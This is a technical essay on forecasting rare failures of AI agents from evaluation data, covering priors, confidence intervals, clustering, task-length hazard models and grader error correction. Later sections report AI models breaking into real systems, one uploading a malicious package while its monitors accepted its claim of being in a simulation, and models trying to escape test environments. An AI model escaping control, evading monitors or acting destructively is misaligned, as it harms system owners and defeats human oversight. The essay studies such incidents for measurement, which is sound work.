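Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tested the same formula on 79 pairings of an AI system with a benchmark, using at most 31 observed outcomes for each. They tried weights from 0.5 to 32, and a weight of 2 did best. Its error score was 0.200, compared with 0.229 for a weight of 32 and 0.25 for always answering 50%. The prior means, which they took from millions of earlier results, did no better than a flat 50%. One reason may be that they had no usable record of the same model for 46 of the 79 pairings, and instead used an overall average close to 50%.

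I would not carry the weight of 2 over to destructive changes.

Benchmark success rates range from near 0 to near 100%, so a system's score on one benchmark is a weak guide to its score on another. Destructive changes are probably rare in most kinds of task, which justifies giving the prior more weight.

Pooling helps more when the forecaster knows something about how the groups differ. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's model phi-4 on each of 34 types of task, from about 27 graded answers per type. Estimates based only on each type's own answers had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Pulling these estimates towards a common average barely reduced the error. It fell to 5.9 points when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly,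 and grouped the task types by benchmark. In a second dataset, users rated their satisfaction on a 100-point scale. For the quarter of groups with the least precise estimates, the preferred method cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 15 points to 7.

All this assumes that the 12 live tasks are independent cases, not 12 runs of one task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks run 20 times each. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate, but grouping them by task gives 7.3. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all the items that could have been in it. More runs of the same items can't remove the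 uncertainty about items that weren't included.

Repeated runs are still useful for learning how $p(x)$ varies between inputs, and pooling them across inputs can make forecasts much more accurate. A task on which a model succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of giving five successes in five runs, but only a 0.2% chance of giving 60 in 60. Someone who takes the five successes at face value will predict 60 out of 60. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, instead fitted one distribution of success probabilities to all the tasks in a benchmark. When they used 5 runs per task to predict measures of success over 60 runs, pooling reduced the average error on a set of 3,600 science questions from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4. On two collections of mathematics problems, which had far fewer tasks, the error fell by a little over half. They recommend direct estimates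 once there are as many runs as the forecast needs.

### What a new model inherits

Some of the agent's record may come from an earlier model. Developers replace their models often, so a forecaster who counts only the current model's cases may have almost none. The simplest way to use the older cases is to predict that the current model will behave as the earlier one did, and developers can check after each release how accurate that prediction was.

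The new model will probably behave somewhat like the old one, because a developer usually reuses much of its training data and many of its training methods, and the new model may work with the same tools and users. The phi-4 result mildly supports this. The share of earlier models that got a question right had a correlation of 0.61 with whether phi-4 did, even though the earlier models came from many developers. But that result measures accuracy on test questions, and a fault like deleting tables may depend on details of training that the developer has since changed. Developers also work on the faults they have seen, so the old record probably overstates how common those faults will be in the new model, and it omits any faults that the new training introduced.

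The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, call this too strict. They accept that after even a small change, the old cases are no longer a sample from the process being predicted. But small changes rarely reduce reliability radically, so they consider the old record only somewhat less relevant, though it is hard to say how much less.

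It might seem enough to argue that the new system is probably better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such an argument guarantees. Suppose the old system's failure rate is known to be $p_A$, and an assessor has confidence $c$ that the new system's rate is no higher. If the new system is no worse, its rate is at most $p_A$. If it is worse, the assessor has said nothing about how much worse, so the rate could be as high as 1. The expected rate of the new system is therefore at most

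$$c\,p_A + (1-c).$$

With an old rate of 0.1% and 99% confidence, this bound is about 1.1%, eleven times the old rate, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. The worst case is extreme, since the first test would expose a system that failed every time. Still, knowing that a system is "probably better" barely improves a forecast unless the forecaster can also limit how bad the unlikely case would be.

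Littlewood and colleagues also found that even complete certainty of improvement doesn't justify using the old system's record as the prior for the new one. The resulting forecast can be too optimistic after the new system passes some tests. Suppose the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, and the new system passes 500 tests. With the old distribution as the prior, the tests make the 1% rate very unlikely, and the expected rate falls to 0.017%. But suppose the update would have reduced a 1% rate to 0.2% and left a 0.01% rate unchanged. The new system is then certainly no worse than the old one, but a partly fixed fault is harder to find by testing, so 500 clean tests are much weaker evidence against 0.2% than against 1%. The expected rate is now 0.063%, nearly four times as high.

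### The record of a development method

A forecaster can also treat each of a developer's models as one case, and ask how often the developer's method has produced a safe one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a method that had succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses, where success meant a product that met its reliability requirement. If the uses are independent, with the same unknown chance of success, and the assessor starts out ignorant of that chance, Laplace's rule gives the next use a probability of success of

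$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After six successes in six uses, the probability that the next product succeeds is $\frac78$, which leaves a 12.5% chance that it falls short. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 98 successes in a row. An assessor could start with a strong belief in the method, but then the successes would add little to it. Littlewood and Strigini thought such beliefs seldom had much evidence behind them.

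They considered even this calculation optimistic, because successive products are often not similar enough to count as repeated trials. They also could not say how similar the products would need to be. For example, they asked how similar building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is to building one that carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically. Answering that would require a measure of similarity between software products, and they wrote that none existed. AI developers have the added problem that they usually change the method itself between models. However, they can give the old and new models the same inputs and compare the outputs, though this measures similarity only on those inputs.

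### Base rates against arguments from difference

People disagree most about which cases are similar when a system has no close predecessor. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished between the *outside view*, a forecast from the base rate of similar cases, and the *inside view*, a forecast from the particulars of the case itself. Kahneman had once belonged to a team whose members expected to write a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months, but it took them eight years. After the team made its estimates, one member was asked about similar teams and recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

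People who favour the outside view for AI start from the record of other technologies, or of earlier AI systems, and distrust the objection that AI is different. Their best argument is that critics can use this objection to dismiss any record. If the last model behaved well, critics can say that the next will be more capable, and if a safeguard has always worked, they can say that a cleverer system will get around it. A system that nobody has built has no fixed properties, so people can always imagine it differing in whatever way supports their conclusion. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so it would be surprising if people could do better by pure argument about a system that doesn't exist.

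The best argument for the inside view is that a record is informative only while the conditions that produced it last. A chatbot that can only write text will not delete a database in a billion conversations. Once it can run commands, that record is worthless, and seeing this requires knowing how databases get deleted. Similarly, electricity and television never took over office work, but neither could have, so their history is weak evidence about whether AI will. Even choosing a reference class takes some understanding of the case. Someone who knows that share prices move more or less at random will look up how much they have varied in the past, and won't expect last year's price to return.

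Both arguments seem right to a point, and much depends on whether the claimed difference has observable effects. "Live credentials make the agent more destructive" predicts a higher failure rate on live databases, and a few hundred supervised tasks would test it. "A capable enough model will behave well until nobody can stop it" predicts the same clean record as "the model is safe". When a record is equally probable under two hypotheses, Bayes' theorem leaves the odds between them unchanged. A clean record therefore doesn't favour either of these hypotheses over the other, and anyone who believes the more worrying one has to defend its prior probability on other grounds.

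For the live database, someone who trusts the base rate might give the prior a weight of 1,000 and forecast 0.4%, while someone who thinks live credentials make a big difference might give it a weight of 10 and forecast 4.7%. If the next 188 live tasks all go well, their forecasts fall to 0.33% and 0.49%, which nearly agree. If the system has never run, $N$ is zero and the formula returns each person's prior mean.

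## From observed counts to expected future failures

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 tasks from the work an agent will do for customers and runs each task once. In 3 of them, the agent takes an unwanted action, such as sending an email nobody asked for. Customers will soon give the agent a million tasks of the same kind, and the developer wants to know how many unwanted actions to expect. Assume for now that the tasks are independent and the labels are correct, although grader errors can matter a lot at such low rates.

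### The rate behind three failures

The observed rate of 0.03% makes the record most probable, but quite different true rates could easily have produced it. A test of this size would find three or more failures about 8% of the time if the true rate were 0.01%, and three or fewer about 8% of the time if it were 0.07%.

An *exact 95% interval* leaves out only the rates that would make the record very surprising. Its ends $r_L$ and $r_U$ satisfy

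$$P(K \ge 3 \mid r_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(K \le 3 \mid r_U) = 0.025,$$

where $K$ follows the binomial distribution with $N = 10{,}000$. This gives an interval from about 0.006% to 0.088%, so the highest plausible rate is 14 times the lowest. The 95% describes the method. A developer who computes such intervals for many evaluations will capture the true rate at least 95% of the time, but this doesn't justify a credence of 95% that one particular interval contains the rate. For that, the developer needs a prior.

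A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½. The statistician Harold Jeffreys designed it so that the conclusions don't depend on whether one works with the rate or with some transformation of it, such as its logarithm. The estimate is then

$$\frac{K + \frac12}{N + 1} = \frac{3.5}{10{,}001} \approx 0.035\%.$$

This is the pooling formula with a prior mean of ½ and a weight of one case. Someone who accepts the prior can be 95% confident that the rate lies between 0.008% and 0.080%. Laplace's rule would give an estimate of 0.040%. With only three failures, choosing between these two priors, both meant to be neutral, changes the forecast by about 14%.

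Many published error bars use neither method. They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, on the assumption that the estimate follows a bell curve:

$$\hat r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{N}} = 0.03\% \pm 0.034\%.$$

The lower end is negative, which is impossible for a rate. The upper end, 0.064%, is a more serious problem because it excludes rates such as 0.07% that are compatible with the record. If the true rate is 0.03%, error bars computed this way contain it only about 80% of the time. Nearly all the misses happen when the test produces one failure or none. The estimate is then too low and the error bars are also narrower, so the developer is confident that the system fails less often than it does.

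Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the bell-curve formula for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but find that it usually understates the uncertainty badly with fewer than a few hundred. For rare behaviour even 10,000 cases are too few, because the approximation also needs many failures. The relative standard error of the estimated rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of failures. Estimating the rate to within 20% therefore takes about 100 failures, which at a rate of 0.03% means running about 320,000 tasks.

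### Projecting to a million tasks

At the observed rate, the expected number of failures in a million tasks, $Mr$, is 300. Multiplying the ends of the exact interval by a million gives a range of roughly 62 to 877.

This range reflects only uncertainty about the rate. Even if the rate were known, the count would vary by chance, though not by much. At a rate of exactly 0.03%, it would fall between about 266 and 334 in 95% of cases. Chance matters more for a shorter projection. The Jeffreys interval for the rate corresponds to between 0.8 and 8 expected failures in the next 10,000 tasks, but a 95% forecast of the actual count runs from 0 to 10.

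The chance of at least one failure, $1-(1-r)^M$, can sometimes be estimated precisely even when the expected number of failures can't. In a million tasks, a failure is practically certain even at the lowest rate in the exact interval. In 1,000 tasks, the expected count is 0.3 and the chance of at least one failure is about 26%, but the exact interval gives a range from 6% to 58%. A developer who can't tolerate a single unwanted action therefore learns from this record that a million tasks are too many, but learns little about whether 1,000 would be safe.

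The projection also assumes that the test had the same mix of tasks as real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose images are 90% cats will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one whose images are 90% dogs will measure 86%. At Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by the shares expected in use. The developer of the agent could do the same for kinds of task, although three failures spread over several kinds would provide very little data on each.

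Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, projected failures for two small language models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, after each had answered the same 90 safety-related prompts 100 times. Counting only harmful outputs, Broadwater projected 5,361 incidents per 100,000 requests for Gemma and 1,262 for GPT-OSS, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Counting failures to refuse as well raised the projections to 19,504 and 1,715, a ratio of about 11 to 1. These projections apply to requests like the test prompts, not to ordinary traffic.

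Broadwater also found that every model had fewer prompts with a perfect record after 100 runs than after 3. This is expected, since a prompt that fails 1% of the time will almost always pass 3 runs but will probably fail at least once in 100. Short tests mainly hide which prompts can fail. They don't make the average failure rate look lower, because each run is as likely to fail in a short test as in a long one.

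### When cases come in clusters

Now suppose that the 10,000 runs came from only 500 scenarios, each run 20 times. If the agent fails once in a scenario, it will probably fail there again, so the 20 runs are partly repetitions of one observation. Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation* $\rho$, the share of the variance between single runs that comes from differences between scenarios:

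$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(x)]}{r(1-r)}.$$

It is 0 if every scenario has the same failure probability and 1 if each scenario either always fails or never does. With $m$ runs per scenario, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by the *design effect*

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the design effect is 10.5, so the 10,000 runs carry as much information as about 950 independent ones. Running each scenario more often would hardly help, because at this correlation 20 runs of a scenario are equivalent to 1.9 independent runs, and adding more can never raise that above 2.

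Clustering doesn't change the expected count of 300 failures in a million tasks, but it makes that figure much less certain. A common adjustment puts the effective numbers, about 0.29 failures in 950 cases, into a version of the exact formula that accepts fractions. The upper end of the interval then rises from 0.088% to about 0.45%, or 4,500 failures in a million tasks, and the lower end falls almost to zero. If tasks are also clustered in deployment, because customers keep giving the agent the same few, the chance of at least one failure is lower than $1-(1-r)^M$, but a failure that does occur is likely to recur.

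The developer should check which scenarios produced the three failures. At such a low failure rate, a correlation of 0.5 means that a scenario that has failed once will fail in about half of its other runs. If the scenarios' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with this correlation, three failures would all come from one scenario about 80% of the time and from three different scenarios only about 1% of the time. Three failures in three scenarios would therefore suggest that the runs are closer to independent and the narrower interval is more accurate. Three failures in one scenario would mean that the developer has found one bad scenario among 500, which gives an exact interval of 0.005% to 1.1% for the share of such scenarios.

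### How much clustering real evaluations have

Correlations of 0.5 and above are common when agents repeat the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had two agents answer each question 64 times, using questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve web search and other tools. The correlation ranged from 0.304, for a GPT-4o agent on the hardest questions, to 0.774, for a GPT-5 agent on the easiest. At these values, 64 runs of one question provide as much information as about 3.2 and 1.3 independent runs, respectively. Mustahsan and colleagues regard a high correlation as good because it means the agent behaves consistently, but it also makes repeated runs less informative about the overall rate.

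They conclude that a tester with a fixed budget should spread it over as many questions as possible. With $n$ questions run $T$ times each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same question. For a fixed total of $nT$ runs the second term doesn't change, but the first shrinks as $n$ grows. If $\sigma_b^2$ is five times $\sigma_w^2$, running 100 questions 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each. (Their own formula for confidence intervals nevertheless divides by all $nT$ runs as if they were independent, which makes the intervals too narrow.)

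Different questions with a common source can also form clusters. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. The effect varies too much between tests for a developer to assume its size.

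Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how clustering affects error bars. In one experiment, a model solved 100 school mathematics problems, drawn either from 100 templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with 10. Ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where tasks are clustered by software repository, the typical correlation within a repository was only 0.034. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0.

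An evaluation with few clusters can't show how much the clusters differ. Resampling whole repositories, a standard way to compute clustered error bars, gave intervals that contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Qiu instead estimated the correlation within clusters from other data and used it to widen the ordinary intervals. For average success rates on the clustered designs, the widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. For SWE-bench, the published results of ten earlier systems were enough to estimate this correlation. A developer testing a new agent could estimate it from repeated runs of the agent's predecessors, if the new agent's failures cluster about as strongly.

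### From short tasks to long ones

So far, every task has counted as one case. But an agent that works for eight hours has more opportunities to go wrong than one that works for ten minutes, so a rate measured on short tasks will probably be too low for long ones. The simplest correction assumes a constant *hazard*, which is the chance of failing in the next minute given that nothing has gone wrong yet. If the agent succeeds on half of all tasks of length $h$, its success rate on tasks of length $t$ is then

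$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares this to radioactive decay and calls $h$ the agent's half-life. Task length means the time a person would need, not the time the agent takes. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks, because it has a 50% chance of getting through the first hour and then a 50% chance of getting through the second. It succeeds on 80% of tasks of about 19 minutes, since $60 \times \ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 19.3$, and on 99% of tasks of about 52 seconds.

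The same reasoning applies to unwanted actions. If the 3 failures in 10,000 came from one-hour tasks and the hazard is constant, the developer should expect about 24 in 10,000 eight-hour tasks.

The hazard would be constant if a long task were a chain of equally risky steps and failing any step ruined the whole task. Ord tested this idea on data from METR, a research non-profit that runs AI agents on software tasks and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. Judged by eye, an exponential curve with one adjustable number fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and 80% on 15-minute tasks. The ratio of these lengths, 0.25, was reasonably close to the 0.32 that constant hazard predicts, given the noise in the data. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long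 Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the 80% length was generally 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% length, whereas constant hazard predicts a factor of 3.1.

Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the hazard can change as the task goes on:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

The hazard is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls with time if $\kappa < 1$ and rises if $\kappa > 1$. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people attempting the same tasks the estimate was 0.37. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. The difference matters most for predictions far from the 50% point:

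| For an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks | Constant hazard | Weibull with $\kappa = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which it succeeds 99% of the time | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Length at which it succeeds 80% of the time | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Success rate on two-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% |

The data don't show that the Weibull curve is right either. METR uses a log-logistic curve, $S(t) = 1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$, and Hamilton found that it fit better for seven models and the Weibull fit better for seven. Ord notes that the task length for 99% success on the Weibull curve is one-twentieth of that on METR's. The curve that fits best at middling success rates gives little guidance at 99%, so anyone who needs that reliability would do better to measure it directly on short tasks.

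METR's tests suggest that agents are less reliable on short tasks than its fitted curve predicts. METR (2026) reports that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and that these failures distort the whole fit. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the estimated task length for 50% success fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. The estimate fell because removing a few odd failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

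### Recovery from errors and differences between tasks

The constant-hazard model treats every error as final, but it can still hold for agents that notice and fix some of their mistakes. An agent that repairs half its errors, at every stage of every task, still has a constant hazard, with a half-life twice as long. The model fails if the chance of recovery depends on the stage or length of the task. For example, suppose an agent with a half-life of one hour can check its finished work and start again once if the work is wrong. Its success rate on one-hour tasks rises to 75%. A constant hazard would then imply a 56% success rate on two-hour tasks, but the actual rate is $1 - 0.75^2$, or 44%.

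Recovery also depends on the kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured how the success of nine models fell as tasks grew longer. For every model, the decline was steepest on a cipher task in which one wrong edit spoils every later step. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the choice of model, so a half-life measured on one kind may be badly wrong for another.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the rest 5 hours. The average success rate is about 50% on one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks it is 39%, well above the 25% predicted from a single one-hour half-life, because almost all the successes come from the easy tasks. Fitting one curve to these results would make the agent seem to become more reliable as it works.

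METR's tasks do differ in this way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when the same model repeated the same task, 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, the figure should have been about 60%. They also found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, although it rises steadily outside that range. Squaring an agent's success rate on 10-minute tasks is therefore likely to underestimate its success rate on 20-minute tasks.

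Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the success curve alone can't show whether the hazard falls during each task. Any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising hazard, if their difficulty varies enough. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. So if difficulty is distributed in the same way at every length, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the success rate on two-hour tasks. In the example with two half-lives, both are 39%.

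Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no support for a falling hazard. In the older of two datasets, the results for all five leading models pointed to a hazard that rises during the task. In the newer one, the same was true for three of the five leading models the method could be applied to. But a less strict version of the analysis, restricted to tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, showed no clear rise for any of ten leading models.

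Even a clear result would depend on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption by giving the language model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic. The model got all the steps right in 697 of 800 runs of a 24-step task, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao repeated the experiment with the model's recommended settings, the model did about equally well on both versions at first, and most of the gap appeared in the last six of the 24 steps. Arithmetic chains differ greatly from software projects, but these results show that a model can do worse on the same steps when they belong to a longer task. If agents do too, multiplying the success rates of a task's parts, measured separately, will overestimate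 success on the whole task.

These data all concern whether agents finish their tasks, and unwanted actions may follow a different pattern. Recovery matters less for unwanted actions, since apologising for an email doesn't unsend it. Differences between tasks matter at least as much as they do for task completion. If only tasks with mailbox access carry any risk, the 24 failures projected for 10,000 eight-hour tasks depend on how many of those tasks include a mailbox and how often the agent uses it, and task length alone doesn't determine either.

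## Errors in the counts themselves

The projection from 3 failures in 10,000 tasks assumed that every label was correct. A million task records are too many for people to read, so developers usually have a language model grade them, and the grader's mistakes carry over into the measured failure rate.

Two numbers describe how accurate a grader is. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean cases that it leaves alone. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity sounds excellent, since it wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean cases. But if the agent really takes an unwanted action in 0.03% of tasks, the share of tasks that the grader flags is

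$$0.9 \times 0.03\% + 0.1\% \times 99.97\% \approx 0.127\%.$$

In a million tasks, that makes about 1,270 flags, of which only 270, or about one in five, are real. A developer who counted every flag as real would report more than four times as many unwanted actions as there were. False positives also hide improvement. If retraining halved the agent's true rate, the flagged rate would fall by only 11%, to 0.113%.

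Overall agreement with people is a bad way to choose a grader for rare behaviour. This grader gives the correct label in 99.90% of cases, but one that never flags anything would be correct in 99.97%.

### Working back to the true rate

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the developer can undo the distortion. Let $f$ be the flagged rate and $r$ the true rate. Flags come from real failures that the grader catches and from clean cases that it gets wrong, so

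$$f = \text{sens} \times r + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - r) = (\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)\,r + (1 - \text{spec}).$$

Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{f + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. In the example, it gives $0.00027/0.899$, which is the correct 0.03%.

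The trouble is in the numerator, which is the flagged rate minus the false-positive rate. When failures are rare, these are two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in either can swamp the difference. In 10,000 tasks the developer should expect 12.7 flags, but about 19% of the time there will be fewer than 10, and the corrected rate will then be negative. More tasks would fix that, but not an error in the assumed false-positive rate:

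| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected rate, if the grader flags 0.127% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.086% |
| 0.08% | 0.052% |
| 0.10% | 0.030% |
| 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 0.15% | −0.026% |

A developer who measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 clean cases could easily get any of the figures in the left-hand column. Estimating the true rate to within 20% would take about 1.3 million cases that people had confirmed as clean, four times as many as they would have to label if they counted the failures themselves without the grader.

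The denominator is zero for a grader that flags clean cases at the same rate as real failures, so the method assumes a grader better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator is small, the correction becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply. For example, with a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 90%, the denominator is 0.1, so any error in the flagged rate grows tenfold.

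*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which cases people should label to shorten the interval. Another estimator, PPI++, starts from the failure rate among cases that people have labelled and adjusts it according to how much more or less often the grader flags new cases than labelled ones. But at a true rate of 0.03%, a random set of 1,000 labelled cases would probably contain no failures, so the rate being adjusted would be zero.

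For rare behaviour, it usually takes less work to have people check the flags. In a million tasks they would read 1,270 records and confirm 270, and dividing by the 90% sensitivity would give an estimate of 300 failures. This method doesn't depend on the false-positive rate. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate only in proportion, so about a dozen known failures are enough to measure it to the same 20% standard. Those failures have to be typical, but the ones that the grader misses are hard to find. In the example there are 30 among nearly a million unflagged tasks, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged tasks would probably contain none.

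### How accurate model graders are

Graders' accuracy varies widely from one job to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar criticisms. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% when checked against a set of calibration labels. Correcting for these error rates lowers a flagged rate of 5% to about 2%, but leaves a flagged rate of 20% almost unchanged because the false positives and misses nearly cancel out at that level.

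Errors also partly cancelled in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measured how often language models recommended products that weren't in a catalogue. Of the grader's 24 mistakes, 8 were false positives and 16 were misses, so the measured rate was off by only 4 percentage points. Misses can't offset false positives in this way when failures are rare, because there are too few failures to miss. When the researchers tried to correct the rates for a film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates were negative, because the specificity estimate was based on only three labelled titles. They also note that their labelling form showed people the grader's verdict, which may have biased the human labels towards it and made the grader look more accurate than it was.

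*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions in long conversations, reports a much worse case. Its grader had a sensitivity of about 20%, and in one batch it flagged nothing while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction can help with that batch, because with no flags the numerator of the corrected rate is zero or negative. For batches where the grader did flag something, the study suggests that the true rate was perhaps 3 to 6 times the flagged rate. It offers this range as a rough illustration, partly because it measured sensitivity over kinds of defect and the flagged rate over single turns of conversation.

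The correction also assumes that a grader is equally sensitive to all failures, but the worst ones may be the hardest to catch. Anthropic tested its monitors on three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Monitors that read the model's reasoning would have caught two. In the third, which worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitors would have missed it because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

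Sensitivity can also change between models. A developer who reuses an old calibration on a new model assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both models' outputs. If the new model fails as often but less obviously, so that the grader's sensitivity drops from 90% to 45%, the developer will find half as many confirmed failures and conclude that the new model is twice as safe.

### What counts as a failure

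The choice of how to define failure can change a rate more than the grader's mistakes do. Counting failures to refuse as well as harmful outputs nearly tripled the gap between the two small models that Broadwater compared. Broadwater's full definition is wider still, covering every output that the grader did not label safe and coherent, including gibberish and outputs labelled "unknown".

A wider definition of failure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that in 10,000 answers one model gives 10 harmful ones and 60 that are gibberish, while another gives 30 harmful ones and 5 that are gibberish. The first model has a third as many harmful answers, but twice as many failures if gibberish is included. It is the better choice for someone worried about misuse, though a help desk would probably be better off with the second.

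Developers also have to decide whether failed attempts count. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model trying to break out of its testing environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. Once such a classifier is running, the rate of successful escapes should fall even if the model tries just as often. To predict what the model would do without the classifier, a forecaster has to count the blocked attempts too.

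A count also depends on its unit. Anthropic's security tests produced four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, but one incident consisted of four runs against the same target, so the total could equally be given as seven runs. Seven is the right figure for calculating a rate per run, although the four runs against the same target are hardly independent.

### Incidents without a denominator

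An evaluation supplies both a number of failures and a number of cases. Most public information about misbehaving agents supplies only the failures.

The largest public collection of this kind is the website *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild. It contains 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents. The project gathered posts from GitHub (where programmers report software problems), Hacker News, LessWrong and X, and used a language model to sort them into fourteen categories. The published figures leave out posts from X and include only reports that the model labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. The site describes the entries as "Reports, not verified events".

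The 3,607 reports cannot give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks those users gave their agents or how many failures they never posted about. Of the reports, 17.2% involve destructive actions and 3.4% (121) describe severe harm, but these are shares of what people chose to post. A user whose agent deleted a database is surely more likely to write about it than one whose agent edited an extra file, so destructive actions are probably a smaller share of all misbehaviour than of the reports.

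Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure came from unnamed sources and covered steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing safeguards or escaping a test environment, including unsuccessful attempts. Some incidents happened in real use and others in tests, including tests meant to provoke misbehaviour.

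The article also says that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because some incidents come from real use rather than test runs. The result would be 2% with 20,000 incidents and 900,000 runs, and 45% with 90,000 incidents and 200,000 runs. The one proper rate in the article is that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but these were adversarial tests with tasks that it couldn't solve without escaping.

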